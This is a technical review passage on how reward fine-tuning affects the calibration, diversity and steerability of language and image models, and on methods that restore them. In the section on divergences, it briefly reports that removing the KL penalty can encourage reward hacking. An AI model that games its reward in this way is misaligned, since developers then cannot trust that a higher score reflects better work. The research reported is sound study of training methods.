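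That was a weak test of RLHF. To save computation, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the same study, LoRA largely protected calibration during SFT, so it may have done the same during RLHF. The model had also lost much of its calibration before RLHF began.

Nakkiran and colleagues' results point to the preference stage instead. They compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT then DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The two studies used different SFT data, preference methods and measures of confidence, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that either stage can worsen calibration, depending on the data and method.

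Across more than 650 evaluations, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. But when base models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave a different answer. Reasoning can therefore worsen calibration even in models that have had no preference training.

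#### Newer models

Xie and colleagues tested five more recent open models on seven tasks. The average ECE was 0.163 for Qwen3 4B, 0.116 for Qwen3 30B, 0.256 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.159 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.111 for GLM-4 9B. ECE also varied widely between tasks. GLM-4's was at most 0.086 on the four classification tasks but 0.315 on trivia questions, where it had to judge its own answers. Xie and colleagues didn't test the matching base models, so their results don't show how tuning changed calibration. The models are also much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, whose calibration could be better or worse.

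### Why rewards push confidence toward certainty

Pretraining and SFT penalize a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct text. On average, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is correct. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on a group of two-option questions but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is $-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673.

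Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds any adjustment that is easy to learn. An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. On hard mathematics problems, it usually can't predict this until it has worked through the solution, which would explain why reasoning worsens calibration.

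Maximizing a reward can make a calibrated model overconfident, even when the reward measures correctness perfectly, because overconfidence can increase the average reward. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time on a group of questions it can't tell apart. If each correct answer earns a reward of 1, the two answers have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution from earlier multiplies the odds by $e^{0.2/0.1} \approx 7.4$, so the model now gives the first answer 92% of the time, although that answer is still right only 60% of the time. The share of correct samples, which equals the average reward, rises from 52% to 58%.

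Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) give a related explanation in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that preference collapse, the exaggeration of small preferences described earlier, carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one answer whether or not that answer is correct.

They call the problem universal, but they chose their four models for being poorly calibrated. They left out the official Llama 3.1 8B chat model partly because its calibration was decent. They also list one of the four, Vicuna 7B, as an RLHF model, but in their appendix they describe it as fine-tuned on about 125,000 conversations shared by users. That is SFT, so Vicuna's ECE of 14.2% is further evidence that overconfidence doesn't require preference optimization.

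### Reward models that favor confident answers

Reward models can also encourage a model to state more confidence in words. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and attached a random high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to some copies of each answer and a random low one (0 to 3) to others. The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copies. They did so even for answers labeled as the worse of a pair, though the preference makes sense only for good answers.

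The tuned generators showed the same tendency. On a test of everyday reasoning, two SFT models gave a fairly wide range of confidence scores, but the versions tuned with PPO or DPO mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

Models that stated more confidence didn't always have a higher expected calibration error (ECE). Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but with Llama 3 8B it gave a lower ECE than SFT in 9 of 12 tests. When the model reasoned through school mathematics problems, for example, its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 and its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after.

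The same calculation gives a small rise in confidence in all 12 tests. PPO therefore seems to have made the model slightly more confident, but usually raised its accuracy by more. For Mistral 7B, the ECE sometimes rose and sometimes fell, mostly by less than two points.

### What temperature rescaling can repair

The simplest repair leaves the model alone and corrects the confidence it reports. Temperature rescaling replaces each option's probability $p_j$ with

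$$p_j(T) = \frac{p_j^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. Developers choose the value that gives the lowest calibration error on a set of labeled questions. They apply $T$ only to the reported confidence, so it can be much higher than would be practical for generating text.

In the example above, $T \approx 5.9$ lowers the overconfident 92% back to 60%. Suppose the base model was also calibrated on two other groups of questions, with confidences of 80% and 95%, and went through the same tuning. Applying $T = 5.9$ to the tuned model's confidences on those groups gives about 78% and 88%. A single $T$ removes most of the overconfidence, but it can't fit every group exactly because tuning distorted their confidences by different amounts.

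Temperature rescaling can't change the order of the options, so the model's choices and accuracy stay the same. If a base model gives the right answer 50% and a wrong one 40%, and tuning changes these to 10% and 85%, no temperature will make the right answer more likely than the wrong one again. A very high $T$ only makes the two nearly equal. With two options per question, rescaling also leaves the questions in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve AUROC.

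A correction based only on a model's confidence also can't separate answers that all have the maximum confidence. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. The paper's correction still brought the average ECE below 5% on most benchmarks, so a model can be well calibrated on average while many of its answers remain tied.

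Developers without labeled questions can use a base model as a reference. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) did this for DeepSeek-V3, a large chat model, on medical exam questions. With the much smaller Gemma 3 12B as the reference, DeepSeek-V3's corrected ECE was 6.7%, not far above Gemma's own 4.4%. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) applies a similar method to models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

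### Fine-tuning for calibration

Further training can change the model's ranking of answers as well as its confidence. In its basic form, Xiao and colleagues' calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) is SFT on the letters of correct answers. They trained on 3,000 questions from MMLU and from medical and school science exams. The table shows ECE on new questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge, a science exam they didn't train on.

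| Model | Before repair | Temperature rescaling | CFT | Rescaling, new exam | CFT, new exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 11.6% | 2.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 4.2% |

CFT cut the ECE from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%, while accuracy rose by one to four points. Judges' ratings of the models' ordinary chat answers stayed about the same overall. On the new exam, however, simple rescaling did slightly better than CFT for two of the four models.

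The comparison also depends on the number of confidence groups used to calculate ECE. When Xiao and colleagues repeated it with 14 groups instead of 10, the order reversed for OLMo 2 on the new exam, with an ECE of 2.7% for rescaling and 5.7% for CFT. CFT still had the lower ECE in five of the eight comparisons.

#### The calibratable regime

Xiao and colleagues explain why calibration need not reduce accuracy in terms of $a^*$, the highest accuracy that a given architecture and training method could achieve with zero ECE. A model with accuracy below $a^*$ is "calibratable", meaning it could in principle reach zero ECE without losing accuracy. Above $a^*$, some calibration error is unavoidable by definition. If $a^*$ is 60%, a model at 50% accuracy can be made perfectly calibrated, while one at 70% can't unless it becomes less accurate. CFT lowered the ECE without reducing accuracy, so they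 conclude that most aligned models are calibratable. But nobody knows how to calculate $a^*$ for a real model, so developers can't use the theory to determine in advance which side of the threshold a model is on.

Xiao and colleagues also trained the models on the text of the questions. This raised accuracy on the original exams to between 60% and 85%, but left the ECE at 4.7% to 9.9%. They had added a term to the loss to keep the ECE low, but for three of the four models, removing it barely changed the ECE and raised accuracy. When the term was removed, Tulu's ECE went from 9.0% to 8.8% and its accuracy rose from 83% to 90%. The term clearly improved calibration only for Vicuna, and it lowered that model's accuracy from 83% to 60%.

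#### SFT after reinforcement learning

Xie and colleagues found that SFT can also make a model's confidence more useful for identifying errors. They used SFT to train a Qwen3 4B model, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on their seven tasks. This lowered its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Training with GRPO or DPO on the same data made its confidence less reliable. They tested the model on the same tasks it was trained on, so the gains might be smaller on other tasks.

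The choice of examples also affected accuracy. On school mathematics, the model's accuracy was 92.5% before SFT. It fell to 83.1% after SFT on the dataset's original solutions but rose to 94.6% after SFT on the model's own correct solutions, probably because these changed its usual way of reasoning less.

More accurate confidence estimates have practical uses. In a trivia test, Xie and colleagues let a model look up information only when its confidence was low. With 58% of the possible lookups, it got 95% of the accuracy gain it would have had from making them all.

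### Putting calibration into the reward

Leng and colleagues tried two ways to correct the reward itself. PPO-M trains the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on the better answer in a pair and low confidence on the worse one. PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores during training. If $\hat r$ is the score for an answer without its confidence statement, $\Delta$ is a running average of such scores and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

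$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5).$$

With a running average of 1, an answer that scores 2 receives a reward of 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0 receives −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%. Neither method requires labels showing which answers are right.

On everyday reasoning questions, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.173 with ordinary PPO, 0.121 with PPO-M and 0.046 with PPO-C, at nearly the same accuracy. But AUROC stayed between 0.56 and 0.58, so the stated confidence was still little help in finding wrong answers. In a more extreme case, PPO-M cut Mistral 7B's ECE on science questions from 0.097 to 0.011 while its AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. The model's average confidence then matched its accuracy, but its confidence in a particular answer was almost no guide to whether that answer was right.

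PPO-C's formula also has a weakness in principle. The adjustment is linear in $s$, so a model maximizes its reward by stating 100% when it expects an above-average score and 0% when it expects a below-average one. It never gains by stating a value in between, such as 70%. A reward based on the Brier score, the squared error $(s-c)^2$ with $c = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, avoids this problem because the expected error is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average squared error is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. But such a reward requires answers that someone can check, so it suits facts and mathematics better than style or opinion.

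How developers score whole answers can also work against calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* repeats an argument that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores higher on average than "I don't know", so training toward such benchmarks encourages guessing.

### What calibration would mean for an image generator

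Most requests for pictures have no single right answer, so calibration needs a different definition for image models. One option is to compare how often a feature appears with how often it should. Given a prompt for a fair coin that has just landed, a calibrated generator would show heads in half of its pictures. If the reward is even slightly higher for heads, tuning could make tails rare.

Researchers could adapt Nakkiran and colleagues' sampling method to requests whose results can be checked. They would take many prompts that each ask for a specific number of objects, generate 50 pictures per prompt, and find the most common count. If the model is well calibrated, then among prompts where 70% of the pictures share the most common count, that count should match the request 70% of the time.

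Tests of reward-tuned image models usually measure attractiveness, prompt-following or variety, so it remains unclear how tuning affects calibration in either sense. Tuning on a reward for correct counts could make a generator repeat the same count more consistently, even when that count is wrong. But it would also make the count right more often, so the calibration error could fall, as it did for Llama 3 under PPO.

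## Can regularization preserve control?

Regularization can preserve some of the variety that reward fine-tuning removes, but few researchers have checked whether it also preserves control. A stronger KL penalty often lowers reward, and in a recent comparison on image models it recovered only a small part of the lost variety. Newer methods recover more by raising the reward of rare outputs, splitting the penalty in two, or using the base model for the early steps of image generation. Most tests of these methods measure how much outputs differ for the same prompt, which doesn't show whether a user who asks for something unusual will get it.

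### A stronger penalty or a shorter run

In image models, collapse on a single prompt is easy to see. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tuned SDXL on PickScore with DRaFT and prompted it with an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn. From six different starting noises, the tuned model produced pictures with much the same pose and background, while the base model's six pictures varied in both. They argue that the cause is maximizing reward without regularization, so a better reward model would not have prevented the collapse.

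The simplest countermeasure is a larger $\beta$. The KL divergence between two diffusion models' finished pictures has no simple formula, so Jena and colleagues penalize an upper bound on it and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c) - \beta \sum_t \big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t,c) \big\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\text{base}}$ are the tuned and base models' noise predictions at step $t$. They trained SDXL and the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 with eight values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 50. SDXL made good pictures at $\beta = 10$, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down there and did best at 0.1. A developer therefore can't copy a good setting from one model to another. Each value took 32 GPU-hours, so trying all eight took 256 GPU-hours for one model and one reward.

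LoRA scaling takes less compute because it is applied after training. Multiplying LoRA's added weights by a number between 0 and 1 moves the model partway back to the base model. Jena and colleagues show that, under some assumptions about the shape of the loss, this is equivalent to penalizing changes to the weights. In their tests, scaling kept the overall statistics of the pictures close to the base model's, but the scaled model still failed to produce many kinds of picture the base model could make, especially on SDXL.

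*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* measures the same trade-off on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With Flow-GRPO's default KL weight of 0.04, the tuned model kept clearly more diversity but scored lower on prompt-following and human preference. The trade-off looked similar for Flow-GRPO and the paper's own method, although the latter would have needed a weaker penalty to reach its best balance.

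The same experiments also support early stopping. Without a penalty, the paper's method produced its best-looking pictures after about 200 epochs, and training much longer made them oversaturated and less diverse. The method reached high rewards far sooner than Flow-GRPO, but at equal reward the two had lost about the same amount of diversity. Stopping early therefore preserves diversity mostly by accepting a lower reward, at least until further training starts to make the pictures worse.

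That point may come too late to preserve control. In Dierking and colleagues' one-sided SFT runs, most of the steerability was gone within the first few dozen updates. A developer who watches only the quality of ordinary outputs might see no reason to stop so soon.

The finite-difference experiments come closer than most to measuring control. They tracked a benchmark's style score, which changed little during tuning. But they compared runs with and without the KL penalty only on prompt-following, preference and diversity, so they don't show whether the penalty helps the model produce requested styles.

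### Why the penalty can miss what is lost

A KL penalty can fail to prevent most of the diversity loss caused by reward fine-tuning. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium with GRPO, using either PickScore or HPSv2 as the reward. They measured diversity mainly with DreamSim, a network that estimates how different two pictures look. Adding a KL penalty recovered between 3% and 10% of the DreamSim diversity that GRPO had removed, and at most 16% on any of their four measures. The penalty lowered the reward in only one of the four setups, so a stronger one might have preserved more diversity.

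They explain the weakness by looking at how the penalty enters each update. Training averages over the model's own samples, and each sample counts in proportion to

$$r - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

If a rare kind of picture becomes too unlikely relative to the base model, the second term raises its probability again, but only when the model samples such a picture. Once the model has stopped producing watercolors, for example, none appear in the training batches, so the term can't make them more likely.

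A developer who monitors only the standard KL divergence could also miss the loss of a style, because the divergence can stay small. Suppose a base model makes watercolors 1% of the time and the tuned model makes them one time in a million, with all other outputs in their original proportions. The standard KL divergence is about 0.010 and stays there as watercolors become even rarer. Forward KL is about 0.082 and keeps growing.

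As Dymetman showed, a weak penalty can also favor a narrow model when the network can't represent the exact optimum. Rearranging an identity from the same paper gives the threshold. If one model is more accurate and another is closer to the base, the objective favors the one closer to the base only while

$$\beta > \frac{\text{difference in accuracy}}{\text{difference in KL divergence from the base}}.$$

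If the narrower model is 5 percentage points more accurate and its KL divergence is 0.5 larger, the threshold is 0.1.

How training uses the reward matters too. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) keeps the KL penalty but changes how the reward reaches the model. Its method, SQDF, predicts the finished picture from a partly denoised one and passes the reward's gradient back through a single denoising step. It also gives the early steps less credit for the reward and reuses diverse, high-scoring pictures from earlier in training. Across different penalty strengths, SQDF mostly gave a better trade-off than DDPO or DRaFT with a KL penalty.

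In one test by Kang and colleagues, each method could query an aesthetic score only a limited number of times. SQDF and SEIKO, an earlier method that also uses a KL penalty, reached nearly the same aesthetic score (7.87 and 7.80), but SQDF's pictures were more diverse, with a DreamSim diversity of 0.53 against SEIKO's 0.24. SQDF also scored 1.14 on ImageReward, which partly reflects how well a picture fits its prompt, while SEIKO scored −1.69. Fine-tuning with SEIKO therefore probably made pictures fit their prompts much less well, despite the KL penalty. Kang and colleagues did not test requests for unusual styles.

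Changing or removing the KL penalty has mixed results in language models trained for correct answers. *SAGE* (2026) summarizes work on removing the penalty, replacing it with forward KL or other divergences, and changing its strength during training. It reports that these changes can widen the range of correct answers but often make training unstable, encourage reward hacking or reduce first-attempt accuracy. Li et al. (2026) report better results in *The Choice of Divergence*. Their method keeps training on samples from the initial model, so outputs the current model has stopped producing still affect its updates. On mathematics and database queries, it improved both first-attempt accuracy and the chance of at least one success in several attempts, and it prevented the model from forgetting other skills. Keeping those skills preserves a form of control, but not the form needed to get an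 unusual style or opinion from the model.

### Letting the base model start the picture

A penalty that applies equally to every sampling step may protect the wrong things in an image model. Because the early steps settle composition and pose, Jena and colleagues argue that regularization should be strong at first and weak at the end. Their Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG) does this during sampling by mixing the two models' predictions:

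$$f_{\text{AIG}}(x_t,t) = \gamma(t)\, f_{\text{base}}(x_t,t) + \big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\, f_\theta(x_t,t).$$

The base model's weight, $\gamma(t)$, starts at 1 when the picture is pure noise and falls to 0 by the end. The base model therefore determines which of the broad possibilities the picture follows, and the tuned model finishes it. AIG needs no extra training and users can adjust $\gamma$, but sampling requires both models.

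Jena and colleagues tested AIG on two generators, each tuned on either PickScore or HPSv2. To measure diversity, they generated 50 pictures for each of 40 complex prompts. AIG gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than a KL penalty or LoRA scaling in every setup. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred AIG's pictures to plain DRaFT's for diversity and quality, and AIG's pictures matched the prompts no worse.

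They also point out that when diversity is measured by comparing a tuned model with its base, standard measures count any difference as a loss, including an improvement that the developer wanted. Their alternative, spectral distance, compares only how widely the two models' pictures spread out. This makes it a fairer measure when all of a model's pictures have become brighter, for example, but it can't tell whether the remaining variety includes the styles that users ask for.

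In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) switch from the base model to the tuned model partway through sampling instead of mixing the two gradually. They call this combined generation. They found that a model tuned with ordinary ReFL had to run at least half of the steps to make good pictures, which still reduced diversity. They therefore trained a new model, also called ImageReFL, to make large improvements in the last few steps.

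ImageReFL adds noise to a real picture up to an intermediate step, lets the model remove it, and trains the model to raise the result's reward. It also keeps the ordinary denoising loss as a regularizer and uses a standard ReFL update every fourth training step. ImageReFL ran only the last 10 of 40 sampling steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the last 5 of 40 on SDXL. The table gives the results with HPSv2.1 as the reward.

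| Generator | Method | Reward (HPSv2.1) | Match with prompt (CLIPScore) | Diversity within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | ReFL | 37.8 | 29.8 | 0.172 |
| SD 1.5 | ReFL with AIG | 36.1 | 29.6 | 0.231 |
| SD 1.5 | ReFL, combined generation | 36.8 | 30.1 | 0.220 |
| SD 1.5 | ImageReFL | 37.0 | 30.4 | 0.220 |
| SDXL | ReFL | 39.3 | 32.0 | 0.153 |
| SDXL | ReFL with AIG | 37.5 | 31.9 | 0.233 |
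| SDXL | ReFL, combined generation | 37.0 | 33.7 | 0.232 |
| SDXL | ImageReFL | 37.0 | 33.6 | 0.212 |

ImageReFL increased diversity over ReFL by 28% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 38% on SDXL, but its reward was lower by 0.8 and 2.3 points respectively. With PickScore as the reward on Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReFL scored 23.54 to ReFL's 23.55, with diversity of 0.217 compared to 0.179. Sorokin and colleagues think some of the lost reward was never a real improvement, because ReFL had overfitted to the score it trained on. Other preference scores support this. On SDXL, for example, ImageReFL had a higher PickScore than ReFL when both were trained on HPSv2.1. The table doesn't include the base models, so it shows how these methods compare with ReFL but not how much of the original diversity they kept.

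Sorokin and colleagues also measured how well pictures matched their prompts. They computed CLIPScore and asked 20 people which set of pictures fit the caption better. ImageReFL beat ReFL in 52% to 71% of these human comparisons, depending on the setup. The 400 captions included requests such as a portrait in the comic style of Jean Giraud, so requested styles affected the result. But the researchers didn't score style separately or compare the result with the base model's.

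Starting with the base model may also protect some requests better than others. Users may keep control of composition and pose, which depend on the early steps. Grain, blur and harsh color depend more on the late steps, which the tuned model still runs. Sorokin and colleagues ran the tuned model without classifier-free guidance because it worked best that way, so a negative prompt could act only during the base model's steps. That might be enough to keep out an object such as an umbrella, but not a glossy finish.

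### Raising the reward of rare outputs

The exact solution derived earlier keeps equally good outputs in their original proportions, so rare ones stay rare. GX-Chen and colleagues correct this with a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the reward and leaves the KL penalty alone. The developer sets a threshold $\tau$ for a good output and takes as the anchor $z$ the good output that the base model is most likely to produce. Outputs that score below $\tau$ keep their original reward. For every other output, the new reward is

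$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

So a good output gets a bonus that grows as its base probability falls. In the exact solution, the bonus cancels the base probability, so every good output ends up equally likely. In the earlier example, a base model makes 49 photographs for every watercolor, and both score equally well. At $\beta = 0.1$, the watercolor's bonus is $0.1 \times \ln 49 \approx 0.39$, and the optimum becomes half photographs and half watercolors.

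GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models, with both checkable tasks and ordinary preference rewards, and on models that design molecules. They report that MARA increased diversity with no loss in quality, with either standard or forward KL. They did not measure steerability.

MARA depends heavily on the threshold, because it ignores differences in reward among the outputs above it. Those outputs can differ greatly in base probability, and at $\beta = 0.1$ a text whose log-probability is 200 lower than the anchor's gets a bonus of 20. Odd wording could earn that bonus as easily as an original idea if the reward model scores it above the threshold. Outputs below the threshold get no bonus, so if a reward model scores a deliberately ugly painting below it even when the prompt asks for one, MARA won't help the user get it.

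Preference pairs can also favor rare outputs. In Diverse Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO, the developer samples many answers to a prompt and pairs a rare good answer (preferred) with a common poor one (rejected). This works against the typicality bias described earlier. Like MARA, the method can make a rare answer more common only if the quality score already rates it highly.

For images, Liu and colleagues combine three changes to GRPO in a method called DRIFT. They generate twice as many pictures as they need for each prompt and train on a group that lies close together, which removes outliers whose extreme rewards would sharpen the distribution too quickly. They add random noise to the prompt's embedding during training, mostly in the early steps. They also reward each picture for differing from the others in its group, with a cap so that the model can't profit from strange,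 low-quality pictures. The quality and diversity rewards have different scales, so Liu and colleagues turn each into an advantage before adding them:

$$\tilde A = A + \lambda A_{\text{diversity}}.$$

A large $\lambda$ slows progress on quality, and a small one preserves too little variety. *GARDO* applies the KL penalty selectively and gives more weight to diverse samples. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore. Coverage is the share of the base model's range that the tuned model still reaches.

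| Model | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score | Coverage | Reward (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.647 | 72.7 | 100% | 0.17 |
| GRPO | 0.376 | 36.2 | 7% | 0.74 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 39.1 | 8% | 0.74 |
| GARDO | 0.444 | 43.1 | 14% | 0.85 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 | 44.0 | 17% | 0.91 |

DRIFT had both the highest reward and the most variety of the tuned models, so increasing variety doesn't have to lower reward. It recovered about a third of the DreamSim diversity that GRPO had removed, but it was trained directly on DreamSim. On the other three measures, it recovered 11% to 23%. The best method reached only 17% of the base model's range.

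Liu and colleagues prove that their diversity reward leaves the best solutions to the original problem unchanged. They present this as an advantage because the diversity reward can't make a worse solution optimal. They acknowledge that, in theory, it also doesn't remove the pull toward collapse. The gains from their method, DRIFT, therefore come from the path training takes, and a longer run might lose some of them. They measured reward, diversity and closeness to the base model's pictures, but not steerability.

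### Splitting the penalty in two

The KL penalty combines two goals. It keeps outputs probable under the base model, and it keeps the tuned model's own distribution spread out. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each goal its own weight in a method called Soft Preference Learning:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

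The entropy $H(\pi)$ is larger when the model spreads its probability over more outputs. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is larger when the model produces outputs that the base model finds improbable. If $\alpha = \beta$, the two terms add up to the ordinary KL penalty. In general, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}.$$

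Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer another, and the base model gives both equally often. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, the tuned model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. If $\beta$ stays at 0.1, raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 lowers this only to 99.9%, and raising it to 0.5 lowers it to 94%. At $\alpha = 1$, the model gives the two answers in the same 80/20 split as the population.

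The method also makes rare outputs more likely when they score no better than common ones, because a larger $\alpha$ reduces the influence of the base probabilities. With $\alpha$ at twice $\beta$, the ratio of 49 photographs to one watercolor becomes $\sqrt{49} = 7$ to one, whereas a weaker KL penalty would have left it at 49 to one.

In Soft Preference Learning, the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts like a sampling temperature for whole answers. Ordinary temperature acts on each token separately, so errors can build up over a long answer. Soft Preference Learning keeps answers in the same order of probability as DPO would, so the best answers stay the most likely.

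Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with their method and with DPO, sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, and plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine combinations, and it beat every sampling method they tried in six of them. High values of $\alpha$ still reduced quality. The best results came from somewhere between ordinary DPO and full proportionality, perhaps because some disagreement between annotators is noise, and a model that reproduces all of it also reproduces their mistakes. Annotators disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the training data.

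The extra variety helped most on hard problems. Given 128 attempts at difficult school mathematics questions, the model trained with Soft Preference Learning beat ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO at a higher temperature by 4%. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium questions, and high-temperature models did worse when they had only one attempt. On two multiple-choice tests, DPO worsened calibration relative to SFT, while training with a larger $\alpha$ improved it, at about the same accuracy as DPO. This is direct evidence that changing the penalty can preserve one form of control, but Slocum and colleagues' main experiments did not test whether the model follows requests for a particular style or view.

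### Variety on neutral prompts is not steerability

With Soft Preference Learning, a gain in diversity may do little for someone with an explicit request. In the earlier charcoal example, the base model complied with 80% of requests, and the effect of tuning at $\beta = 0.02$ depended on whether the reward ranked the drawing or the photograph higher. Setting $\alpha$ to twice $\beta$ replaces the tuned model's odds with their square root.

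| Reward on the charcoal request | Compliance after ordinary tuning | Compliance with $\alpha = 2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing scores 0.1 higher | 99.8% | 96% |
| Photograph scores 0.1 higher | 3% | 14% |

In both cases the outputs become more varied. When the reward already favors the request, that variety slightly reduces control. When the reward favors the photograph instead, compliance improves, but only to 14%. The method keeps outputs in the same order of probability, so it can't correct a reward that ranks them wrongly.

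A test with neutral prompts would show an improvement in diversity without detecting either problem, so the higher diversity scores for MARA, DRIFT and AIG don't establish that users of those models have more control. The prompt-matching scores in the work of Jena, Sorokin and Kang are closer to measuring control, but an average over ordinary captions can stay high even when a model can no longer produce a few unusual styles.

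The most direct evidence on steerability is still Dierking and colleagues' finding that a weaker penalty made models harder to steer, at least on multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues' comparison could provide similar evidence for image models, since GRPO, the KL penalty and DRIFT all start from the same base model. Giving the base model and each fine-tuned version the anti-aesthetic prompts described earlier would show whether the recovered variety includes pictures that people ask for.

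## Can conditioning and guidance restore control?

Conditioning and guidance can restore some of the control users lose to reward fine-tuning, but each method restores a different kind. Training a model to adapt to examples in its prompt preserves most of the pretrained model's steerability and variety. Mixing a tuned model with its base lets users set how strongly the learned preferences affect the output, but not which style or view they get. Asking a language model for several answers at once makes its output more varied without further training.

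### Training on many answers from one source

Spectrum Tuning, the method that Sorensen and colleagues propose, is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on data arranged in an unusual way. Ordinary SFT pairs each prompt with one good answer. In Spectrum Tuning, each training sequence contains many outputs from one source, such as one person's survey answers, poems in the same form or repeated draws from a random distribution. The training code builds and uses a sequence in three steps:

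1. It starts with a description of the task, which it leaves out 20% of the time.
2. It adds examples in random order. Each has an output and sometimes an input, such as the survey question.
3. It computes the loss on the outputs only. If the description is missing, the first output doesn't count either, because the model has nothing to predict it from.

Suppose a description says that the answers come from a country where 70% of people support a policy. When the model predicts the first answer, its average loss is lowest if it gives support a probability of 70%, so it learns to cover both views. After several answers from the same person, it can lower its loss by shifting its predictions toward that person's views. The same loss therefore trains the model to vary its answers when the prompt contains little information and to be steered by the prompt when it contains more. Training makes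 only one pass over the data, because repeated passes could make the model overconfident.

Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to the pretrained versions of the same Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, then tested them on tasks from data sources not used in training. On multiple-choice tasks, accuracy matched the pretrained model's in 10 of 15 comparisons, beat it in 3 and fell short in 2. The probabilities improved more consistently, with a lower loss in 14 of the 15. On the World Values Survey, Gemma's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.006 after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 0.015 for the pretrained version and 0.223 for Google's instruction-tuned version.

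The next table shows results averaged over the three model families. The first two rows show the number of distinct valid answers among 100 samples, on 22 tasks whose answers a program can check. The third row gives the distance between the model's probabilities and a target distribution, such as real poll results. A distance of 0 is a perfect match.

| Measure | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning | Spectrum Tuning of the instruction-tuned model |
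|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct valid answers, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 | 33.4 |
| Distinct valid answers, description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 | 45.2 |
| Distance from the target distribution | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

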